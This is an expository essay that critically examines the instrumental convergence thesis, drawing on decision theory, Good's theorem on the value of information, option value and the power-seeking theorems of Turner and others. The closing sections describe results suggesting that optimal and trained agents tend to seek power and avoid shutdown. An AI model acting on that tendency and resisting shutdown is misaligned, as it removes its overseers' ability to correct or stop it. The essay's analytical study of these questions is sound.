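Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology at so little cost that it would seek them even where people do not. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right. Whatever an agent wants, greater ability should improve its chance of success, and it will often need less time and material. But we can't tell from its ability how much it minds the costs that remain. Greater ability also improves the alternatives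 to acquiring resources and technology, and an agent that can already get what it wants directly has less need to prepare.

### Sia and her unknown desires

Gallow examines the pursuit claim on its own by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose final goals we know nothing about, and asking which choices we should expect her to make. He counts an act as convergent in a weak sense if her chance of choosing it from n acts is better than 1/n.

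In the model, a *world* is a way for everything to be, including the whole of history. Sia's desires are a function D that gives each world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility, where the outcomes are worlds and D gives their values. P_A(W1) is the probability of world W1 on the supposition that she does act A.

Since we do not know which function D is, Gallow spreads our probabilities over all the functions it could be. He calls Sia's desires *randomly sampled* if those probabilities meet three conditions:

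- We do not expect any world to satisfy her better than any other. Let μ be the value we expect of each.
- Each world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much she values some worlds tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

The results also depend on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose Sia can have tea, have coffee or let a coin decide. If the worlds record only which drink she gets, the coin can lead to the same worlds as the other two acts. Gallow calls this a *small-world* decision. The coin can't be better than both other acts, because it gives her an even chance of each drink, so its expected value is the average of theirs.

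If the worlds also record how Sia got her drink, no two acts can lead to the same world, which makes this a *grand-world* decision. She may now like the coin best because she enjoys the suspense. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desire functions would make it her uniquely best choice.

He thinks grand worlds are the right ones to use because real agents face grand-world decisions. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, we should not rule out by assumption that she would rather keep calculating than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

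### What the model predicts for a single choice

If Sia's desires are randomly sampled, then for any two acts in a one-off decision, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first. This is because every desire function that favours one act can be flipped around μ, so that a world that was 3 above μ is now 3 below it. The flipped function favours the other act and is as likely as the original. If Sia's only options are to seize a power station and to leave it alone, we should give even odds to her preferring either one.

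With three or more acts, one can be more likely than the others to be the best even when the odds between each pair are even. Gallow also assumes that the agent's values for worlds all follow the same normal distribution, or bell curve, and proves that in a grand-world decision, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely the agent is to choose it. In his example, the chances of the agent choosing each of the three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

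This happens because averages vary less than single draws. Imagine drawing Sia's value for each world out of a hat. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is a single draw. If it could equally well lead to any of four worlds, its expected utility is the average of four draws, and the high and low ones tend to cancel out. More precisely, if a single draw has a standard deviation of σ, the expected utility of act A has a standard deviation of

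σ × √(P_A(W1)² + P_A(W2)² + …)

An act usually has to be well above average to beat all its rivals, and an act whose value varies widely is well above average more often. It is well below average more often too. Gallow's percentages are the ones we get if the three acts lead to one, two and four equally likely worlds:

| Worlds the act may lead to | Standard deviation | Best of the three | In the middle | Worst of the three |
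|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00σ | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Two | 0.71σ | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Four | 0.50σ | 29% | 42% | 29% |

Sia may still choose an act no matter how much it leaves to chance. Suppose an act could lead to so many worlds that its expected utility is almost sure to be close to μ. Then it is the best act only if the expected utilities of all the others fall below μ, and each has an even chance of doing that. With two other acts, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. Gallow proves that this is the lowest the probability can be, so in a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one, which is 12.5% when there are four. She has about a 30% chance of choosing the coin, compared with 35% for each of the drinks.

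This gives little support to Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia may not be able to foresee what she would decide after improving her own mind. Staying alive may also leave more to chance if she is very disruptive. And the tendency is weak. Gallow compares it to people's liking for round numbers. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. He also finds that Sia tends to keep her desires and to keep more choices open in decisions with several stages. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

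### Are real goals anything like random?

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and several readers objected to his third condition because agents tend to value similar worlds alike. If we learn that Sia is delighted with a world that contains a million paperclips, we can guess how she feels about one that contains a million and one.

The even odds for pairs of acts can survive this objection, because they require only that each desire function be as likely as its upside-down twin. That can be true even if similar worlds have similar values. The tendency to avoid chance is less secure. If an act leads to four worlds that are much alike, their values tend to rise and fall together, so they cancel out less. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the standard deviation of the act's expected value would be 0.92σ rather than 0.50σ, and the act would do almost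 as well as one with a certain outcome.

The guaranteed minimum chance can disappear. Suppose Sia cares a lot about which drink she gets and only slightly about how she gets it. This is still a grand-world decision, but tea by coin toss is worth almost the same to her as tea by choice. As her feelings about the coin weaken, her chance of choosing it falls from 30% towards zero.

Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which relies on counting the states an agent could reach. Suppose we replace an agent's off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to enter Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with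 that reply, but anyone who gives it can no longer argue from the number of states.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the third condition on the grounds that ignorance of an agent's goals does not justify it. He instead requires that swapping the values an agent assigns to two outcomes produce an equally likely assignment. But this treats every pair of outcomes the same, so it can't reflect the idea that a million paperclips are more like a million and one than like none.

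A different objection is that developers do not choose goals at random. Gallow acknowledges that if we train Sia for a task, she may be more likely to want to do that task than any one of the other things she could want, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. One reader of the draft thought this objection decisive, because the only non-arbitrary probabilities over goals are those the actual training procedure produces. Thorstad (2024) similarly complains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results which assume almost nothing about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

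Even when training gives an agent the wrong goal, that goal may be closely related to the task. Thorstad's 2026 paper describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural probabilities he could think of, to be charitable to the convergence thesis. If they are wrong, he asked, which probabilities would make Sia likely to seek power? That is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from complete ignorance of an agent's goals. But the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible goal may still be very unlikely to result from a particular training process. So someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and reject random sampling, but they then have to find out which goals training produces. Gallow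 ends by calling for empirical work on that question.

### Getting into a better position

Jeremy Gillen, another reader of the draft, thought that one-off choices were irrelevant. Better technology is a shared subgoal because it helps an agent pursue its goals later, and an agent facing a one-off choice has no later choices to make.

Gallow answered that the results extend to plans. A *resolute* agent picks the best whole plan at the start and sticks to it, so it makes only one choice, and for any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one. He saw two opposing tendencies in plans that begin by seeking power. If an early step opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, which makes the step more likely. But such plans may also leave more to chance, which makes the step less likely. He had no idea which tendency would be stronger in Gillen's case. Gillen replied that almost all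 of the *best* plans could still start the same way even if the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

Gillen's case has a million time steps and a thousand numbers for the agent to adjust, but a much smaller case shows where they disagree. Suppose an agent has ten moves in which to set a dial that runs from −100 to 100 and starts at 0. With each move it can turn the dial one notch up or down, or leave it alone. It can instead spend its first move fitting a lever, after which each turn moves the dial ten notches. If the agent only wants to get the dial as close as possible to some target, fitting the lever is the best first move for 170 of the 201 possible targets, because without it the dial can't go beyond 10 in either direction.

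Now suppose the agent cares about whole sequences of moves for their own sake, and the values it assigns them are independent, as in Gallow's model. Each of its four first moves begins the same number of sequences. So the chance that the best sequence starts with the lever is one in four, the same as for leaving the dial alone.

Gillen's conclusion seems to depend a great deal on how we assign probabilities to desires, though he allowed only that it depends on this "a little". The lever is a shared subgoal for agents that care about where the dial ends up, but not for agents with separate preferences about every route. Nearly all the goals that people discuss, such as making paperclips or delivering parcels, are about where things end up, which favours Gillen's conclusion. But the pursuit claim still depends on how many moves it takes to fit the lever. If it took nine of the ten moves, the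 agent could then reach only −10, 0 and 10, all of which it can reach without the lever, so no target would make the lever worth fitting.

### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that a capable agent maximises expected utility. One popular argument for this is that other agents can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with a cherry, a trader can sell it a banana, then an apple, then the cherry again. The agent has lost three pennies and gained nothing, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

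In *Summary*, a short account of Adam Bales's paper "Will AI avoid exploitation?", Harris divides the argument from exploitation into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do. Bales concludes that the argument fails, and each claim is open to doubt.

Coherence is another subgoal, and an agent should pursue it only when the benefits are worth the effort. Bostrom discusses agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. A bookmaker could offer such an agent a set of bets that each look good to it but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, has little to lose from some incoherence and saves the effort of correcting its beliefs.

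It is also doubtful that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to adopt a *dominated* strategy unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some other available strategy in at least one respect and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows this. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms, which Thornley lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Their theorem does not imply that an agent that violates one of these axioms will adopt a dominated strategy.

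Completeness requires an agent to rank any two options, even if only as equally good. Suppose an agent can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Paris, and still can't if the hotel in Rome is made slightly worse. It might swap Rome for Paris, then swap Paris for Rome with the worse hotel, and end up with a holiday it likes less than the one it started with. But it can avoid this by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already given up. The agent still violates completeness, but nobody can exploit it in this way.

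Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument that training might penalise agents that suffer sure losses until only those that maximise expected utility remained. He still assumes that agents maximise expected utility, because this is the standard account of instrumental rationality in the field and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

That compatibility makes prediction difficult. For any act in a grand-world decision, some desire function makes it the best one, so knowing that an agent maximises expected utility does not by itself rule out any act. The agent that keeps paying for fruit may enjoy trading. We can call its behaviour a mistake only if we already know that it cares about fruit and pennies and not about the swaps.

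The instrumental convergence thesis can also hold for less orderly agents. An agent that can't decide between Rome and Paris but needs a passport for either has reason to renew its passport, and we can predict that it will if the fee is low enough.

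## Gathering information before acting

Before an agent pays to renew its passport, it might check whether the old one has expired. Checking is a subgoal too, and most lists of the subgoals that different agents would share include gathering information. Bostrom puts it under cognitive enhancement, and Tarsney treats it as one way for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. No other subgoal on these lists is supported by as strong a proof.

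In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note showing that free information never lowers expected utility, a result now called Good's theorem. He was answering a puzzle about why we should prefer to act on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published after his death. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces a similar argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

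The proof is short. Suppose an agent can choose now or first learn which of several results, E1, E2 and so on, is true. Let A be the act it would choose now. The expected utility of A is the average of what A is worth given each result, weighted by the chance of that result:

EU(A) = P(E1) × EU(A given E1) + P(E2) × EU(A given E2) + …

If the agent learns first, it can still do A whatever the result. It will do something else only if that has a higher expected utility given what it has learned. So learning first can't lower any term in the sum, or the total. It raises the total if there is some chance of a result after which A would no longer be the best act.

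The argument establishes the usefulness claim for free information whatever the agent wants, whether paperclips or digits of π. But information is free only if the agent minds nothing about getting it, including the learning itself. An agent that loves surprises, for example, loses something it values when it reads the last page of a novel first.

The theorem is also about expected utility, and true information can still lead an agent to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to him, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so he would stay in. If he learns that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so he goes. If it is windy, he gets 6 and would have been better off not knowing.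 Finding out whether it is raining is still a good idea, because it raises his expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose our courier's label has smudged, and the parcel is for either number 16 or number 18. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is for 16. Delivering to the right house is worth 10 to him, and delivering to the wrong one is worth nothing. If he guesses now, he should guess 16, which has an expected value of 6.

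He could ask a passer-by who is right 80% of the time, whichever house is the right one. If the passer-by names 16, the courier will be more confident in 16. If the passer-by names 18, the chance that the parcel is for 16 falls to:

0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

So he should switch to 18. He will then follow the passer-by's suggestion and be right 80% of the time, which makes asking first worth 8. He should be willing to give up anything less than 2 for the answer.

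Asking a passer-by who is right only 55% of the time would not help him. If the passer-by said "18", the chance of 16 would fall from 60% to 55%, so 16 would still be the better guess.

| How often the passer-by is right | Chance of 16 after hearing "16" | Chance of 16 after hearing "18" | Value of asking first | Gain over guessing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 55% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 86% | 27% | 8 | 2 |
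| 100% | 100% | 0% | 10 | 4 |

So an agent has reason to gather information only if it believes that the answer could change what it does, not just what it believes, and only if it expects to gain more than it gives up to get the answer. This depends on the courier's other beliefs as well as his view of the passer-by. If he were already 90% sure of number 16, he should still go there even if someone who is right 80% of the time told him otherwise. His desires matter too. If the two households took in each other's parcels, so that either door would do, even a perfect answer would be worth nothing to him.

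Further information can also lose its value quickly. Suppose the courier has asked one passer-by who is right 80% of the time and could ask another who is equally reliable and answers independently. If the first named 16, asking the second is worth nothing, because a conflicting answer would only return his confidence in 16 to 60%, and he would still choose it. Asking the second is worth about 0.73 if the first named 18, because a conflicting answer would change his choice to 16.

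Even when one way of gathering information is worthwhile, the agent may have a better option. If the courier can phone the customer for a definite answer at a cost of 1, phoning is worth 9, which is more than he can expect from relying on a passer-by. Delay is often the main drawback of gathering information. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. The agent may need to know which shops are open, but any further research would keep the person waiting.

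An agent may also want information for decisions it can't yet foresee. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds if the agent is unsure which decision it will face, as long as it takes account of that decision when it arises. So the courier might learn the layout of a district before he has any parcels for it. But the theorem compares choosing now with choosing after learning something, and it doesn't show that an agent should keep learning forever. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that an agent that always had more free information available, and always waited for it, would never act.

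For the pursuit claim, this means we can expect many agents to seek some information, but not the same information or the same amount. An agent that already knows more has fewer questions whose answers would change its plans. Greater ability may also make answers easier to get, so we can't tell from ability alone whether an agent will put more or less effort into finding things out.

### When learning changes the situation

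The proof assumes that learning affects the agent's beliefs and nothing else that matters to the choice. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. He checks the match by lighting it, so he learns that it was dry but can no longer use it.

Other people can have the same effect as the lit match if they react to what the agent learns. Suppose the courier's customer values her privacy and will pay him 7 rather than 10 if she finds out that he has been asking about her. Asking the better passer-by is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is less than the 6 he expects from guessing. If he could ask without her finding out, the answer would again be worth up to 2. Someone might also turn down a free genetic test if an insurer could demand the result and raise their premium.

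The agent must also trust the way it will think afterwards. Skyrms's condition is that if the agent supposes its later probability for a claim will be x, its present probability for the claim, on that supposition, should also be x. Ulysses doesn't meet this condition when he sails towards the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he thinks the rocks would be just as dangerous even if he were convinced. He therefore has good reason not to listen, and to have himself tied to the mast in case he does.

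In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler problem with inexact observations. Imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, numbered from 0 to 59. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring numbers. Before looking, a gambler thinks odd and even are equally likely. A bet on either costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so she buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves her with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads her to buy the losing bet, so she shouldn't look.

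Good's proof doesn't cover this case because the things she might learn overlap. Her glance leaves open 52, 53 and 54 if the hand is at one position, and 53, 54 and 55 if it is at the next. If she could tell exactly which three numbers her glance had left open, she could work out that the hand was at the middle one. Some philosophers think that people can always tell what their evidence is. If they are right, the example fails. Ahmed and Salow reply that this view is at least not obvious, and that the theorem is not a platitude if it depends on how perception works.

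### Aversion to risk and to unknown odds

Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that looking for more evidence is sometimes not instrumentally rational, because the possible gains don't make up for the risk of being misled. The agents she considers care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average value.

In the theory that Buchak went on to develop, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse agent, this function might be the square of the chance. Suppose such an agent values getting nothing at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2. A lottery will draw a number from 1 to 100, and she can choose between two options:

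- **The safe option** pays $1 million whatever the number.
- **The gamble** pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11, and $1 million on 12 to 100.

The gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 to her, so she prefers the safe option, which is worth 1. Now someone offers to tell her whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options pay $1 million. If it isn't, the gamble gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65, so she would take it. If she accepts the offer, then, she will get nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11 and $1 million on the rest. This is the same gamble she prefers to avoid, so she should refuse the offer.

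The lottery is a version of one that the economist Maurice Allais devised, and many people's choices in it fit this pattern. Philosophers disagree about whether those choices are rational. Some think the agent's preferences are defective because a bookmaker could charge her for keeping quiet. Ahmed and Salow set out several replies without endorsing them, including that no bookmaker knows her preferences well enough to do this.

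Risk aversion can also make information more valuable to an agent. If the courier squared his chances in the same way, guessing would be worth 0.6² × 10 = 3.6 and asking the better passer-by first would be worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4. The answer would be worth 2.8 to him, more than if he maximised expected utility. To predict whether a risk-averse agent will seek information, we need to know which risks the information would lead it to take.

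A similar problem arises for agents with *imprecise* probabilities, whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities for an event. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent can bet that the next ball will be yellow or black, or that it will be yellow or red. It judges each bet by the lowest chance of winning that its evidence allows. The first bet has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, while the second bet's chance could be as low as 1/3, so the agent prefers the first.

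The agent could first find out whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of black could be as low as 0, while the chance of red is at least 1/3, so the agent would switch to yellow or red. Looking first would therefore leave it with the bet it now thinks is worse, so it would pay not to look.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories. They prefer theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it.

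### Paying for ignorance

Even an agent with precise probabilities and no special aversion to risk may give up something it values to avoid information. In Gallow's case *Pay for Ignorance*, Sia, the superintelligent agent from the previous section, now wants only paperclips, and each one is worth as much to her as the last. She makes two decisions. At stage 1 she can give us 90 paperclips or none, and at stage 2 she can give us one paperclip or none.

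Yesterday we analysed her program and predicted what she would do at stage 2. If we predicted that she would give us the single paperclip, we awarded her 100 paperclips in advance. At stage 1, we tell her what we predicted if she keeps her 90 paperclips, but not if she hands them over. Our predictions are never wrong, and she knows all of this.

Gallow supposes that Sia follows *evidential* decision theory, which means she picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she doesn't know the prediction at stage 2, she would be glad to learn that she pays, because she could then conclude that she has the 100 paperclips. If she does know it, she would learn nothing new from paying and would only lose a paperclip, so she won't pay.

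What Sia does at stage 1 depends on how she plans. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. If Sia is sophisticated, she realises that if she learns the prediction, she won't pay at stage 2. We will have foreseen that, so she expects to end up with nothing. If she pays 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, she will also pay the single paperclip at stage 2. We will have foreseen that too, so she pays the 90, expecting to end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips.

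| Sia's plan | Paperclips she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Pay 90 to stay ignorant, then pay 1 | 9 |
| Keep the 90, learn the prediction, pay nothing | 0 |
| Keep the 90, learn the prediction, pay 1 anyway | 99 |

A resolute Sia follows the third plan, which is the best. She keeps her 90 paperclips, learns that we predicted she would pay, and pays the single paperclip even though she could now keep it, so she ends up with 99. A sophisticated Sia can see that this plan is better but doesn't trust herself to carry it out. If she could bind herself at stage 1 to pay later, she would do the same as the resolute Sia.

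With these payoffs, it matters that Sia is an evidential agent, although Gallow remarks that it doesn't. A causal decision theorist considers only what an act would bring about. At stage 2 the award is already settled, so a causal Sia would keep the last paperclip whether or not she knew the prediction. She would gain nothing from ignorance, so she wouldn't give up 90 for it. This fits Skyrms's more general result that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, given suitable conditions on what counts as free information, but fails for evidential decision theory.

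Resolute agents could also accept the free information about the lottery and the urn. They could listen and still take the safe $1 million, or look and still bet on yellow or black. Good's proof relies on an agent still being able to do, after learning, what it would have done otherwise. The sophisticated agents in these cases avoid learning because they expect that they would then choose differently.

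To avoid their counterexamples, Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing the theorem with the claim that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent may choose any form of dependence, including doing the same thing whatever the answer. Learning the answer is often how the agent does this, but there are other ways. Someone betting on a coin could program a computer to check what the coin is made of and bet accordingly, without finding out herself.

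## Keeping options open

An agent can use information only if it still has a choice to make. Once our courier has pushed the parcel through somebody's door, he gains nothing by asking a passer-by. So an agent that expects to learn more has a reason to put off any choice it can't undo.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reason in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). They were thinking of decisions to develop wild land, which people often can't restore afterwards. Suppose a town could build a dam that would flood a valley for good. From next year on, the dam would be worth 10 to the town, and building it now would add 1 for this year's electricity. There is an even chance that a plant in the valley has an important medical use. If it does, the valley is worth 16 unflooded, and if it doesn't, the valley is worth nothing. Botanists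 will know the answer within the year. The town's options are worth:

- building now: 1 + 10 = 11
- never building: 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8
- waiting for the botanists: 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13

The town should wait, though it would be right to build if it had to decide today. Without the botanists it would build next year anyway and get 10, so the prospect of learning adds 3 to the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher called this gain a quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the town is only comparing averages.

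The town has to believe it will learn something in time that could change its decision. It also has to believe the dam is irreversible, since otherwise it could build now and restore the valley later. And it must not lose too much by waiting. If this year's electricity were worth more than 3, the town should build now.

In "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'" (1979), David Kreps considered a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agent is unsure what it will want. Suppose Ines is booking a restaurant for next month and has three to choose from. The first serves only fish, the second serves only steak, and the third serves both. The dish she is in the mood for that night will be worth 10 to her and the other will be worth 4, and she thinks the two moods are equally likely. The first two restaurants are therefore each worth 7 to her on average, and the third is worth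 10.

Kreps began with an agent's preferences between menus and made two main assumptions about them. Adding items never makes a menu worse, and if adding certain items to a menu gains nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu gains nothing either. He proved that such an agent acts as if it had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by adding up, over those tastes, the value of the best item on the menu:

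value of menu = (value of best item given taste 1) + (value of best item given taste 2) + …

The tastes in the sum can be given different weights, as when Ines weights her moods by how likely they are. She prefers the longer menu because she believes that her tastes may change and that she will be able to act on them. If she were sure of wanting fish, she would lose nothing by booking the fish restaurant.

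A capable agent may have neither of these beliefs. If it knows what it wants and how to get it, a second option may be of no use to it. But *we* may not know what it wants, and from our point of view its possible goals are like Ines's possible moods. We may then be able to predict that it will keep its options open, even if it sees no value in doing so.

### Take or Wait

In Gallow's example *Take or Wait*, a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown, is offered a prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, and she has to take the last one if she gets that far. If her values for the prizes are independent and have the same distribution, each prize is equally likely to be her favourite. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so she has a one in five chance of taking it. She is four times as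 likely to wait, even though she is just as likely to prefer the first prize to the second as the second to the first.

A resolute Sia compares whole plans. There are five, one for each prize, and four of them begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia predicts what she would do if she waited. Her desires won't change, so she expects that waiting would get her the best of the other four prizes, and she takes the first prize only if it is better than that. Gallow warns that the tendency to wait may not be equally strong in both kinds of agent. It is equally strong in this case because Sia's desires stay the same and, unlike in *Pay for Ignorance*, we don't reward her for being predictable.

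Sia waits to get the prize she wants, not to keep her options open. If she wants the fourth prize, she will wait for it just as patiently if we remove the second, third and fifth. This model also has no penalty for waiting. Suppose instead that each prize is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and that each day of waiting subtracts 0.1 from the value she gets. Her chance of taking the first prize immediately then rises from 20% to about 42%.

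### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results about options. It models the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action will lead. Those probabilities depend on the agent's current state and action, not on how it reached that state. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how much the agent wants to be in it.

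The agent tries to maximize its total reward, counting a reward t steps away at γ^t times its full value. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't undo its choice. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Each room has two spots beyond the entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle at either one. In the left-hand room, it can settle at only one, although it can keep visiting the other by going back and forth.

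Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They measure it by the reward an agent could get on average, over the reward functions it might have:

power in state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total over the whole future into something like an average per step.

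Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. At shutdown, the agent gets whatever that one state is worth, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, it gets the better of two draws, which is 2/3 on average. For a very patient agent, the results are:

| First move | Power afterwards | Chance that it is the best move |
|---|---|---|
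| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |

An agent that cared only about the first state it entered would be equally likely to make any of the three moves. Future options affect an agent's choice only if it also cares about later states.

### What "most reward functions" means

The percentages in the table depend on the rewards being independent draws, but the theorems don't. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues take one at a time and count the ways of rearranging its reward values among the states. Going right is better than going left for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements make right better as make left better.

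For example, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both spots on the left at 2, both spots on the right at 1, and everywhere else at 0. It will shut down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will go right instead.

One of the two main theorems is that, for most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options give an agent more power. Here, one state has more options than another if it offers a copy of everything the agent could do from the other state, once we relabel the states, and something else worth doing. The other theorem is that an action leading to more options is more often the best action. This requires that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of the two actions being compared.

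Both proofs work by swapping rewards. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, so we can pair each left-hand state with its copy on the right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards within each pair produces one that favours going right. Each function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

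Another result covers agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. For most reward functions, these agents don't end up in any particular state that they can never leave. Researchers often represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it. The theorems also predict more welcome behavior. In a room with a vase, an agent tends not to smash the vase straight away, because doing so would remove every option that requires an intact vase.

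Many pairs of options don't satisfy the copying condition. Tarsney also points out that in many situations we can't rank the agent's options by any suitable notion of power, so a tendency to seek power won't help us predict what it will choose.

Even when one option does give more power, most agents may not choose it. Turner and colleagues show this with a choice like a fork in the road. One road leads to three destinations, while the other leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. On the same assumptions about rewards as before, the first road gives a power of 3/4 and the second gives 2/3. But a patient agent takes the second road whenever it leads to the agent's favourite destination, which happens two times out of three. The agent already knows where it wants to go, so it doesn't mind losing access to the third destination.

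### From ideal agents to trained ones

These theorems are about agents that always act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the reward function developers use in training. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it favour the first set, we can rearrange them so that it favours the second. If we can always do this in n different ways, without ever arriving at the same settings twice, then settings that favour the second set outnumber those that favour the first by at least n to one.

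Their example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four. The result also holds for procedures that don't maximise anything, such as a dial numbered from 1 to 6 that sends the player left only when set to 1. It doesn't hold for a procedure that chooses death whatever its settings, because we can't retarget it.

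We still need to know which settings or goals an agent is likely to have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the agent's training, meaning those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. More than one goal can fit, as in their example of an agent trained to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

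Suppose a trained agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Its training didn't settle the value of states it never visited, so rearranging those values still gives a goal that fits the training. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states makes carrying on better for a sufficiently patient agent. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training will lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if there are nine.

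The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that every goal that fits is equally likely, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. It also assumes that no reward is negative. If carrying on meant returning repeatedly to states the agent disliked, it might still prefer to shut down after the swap.

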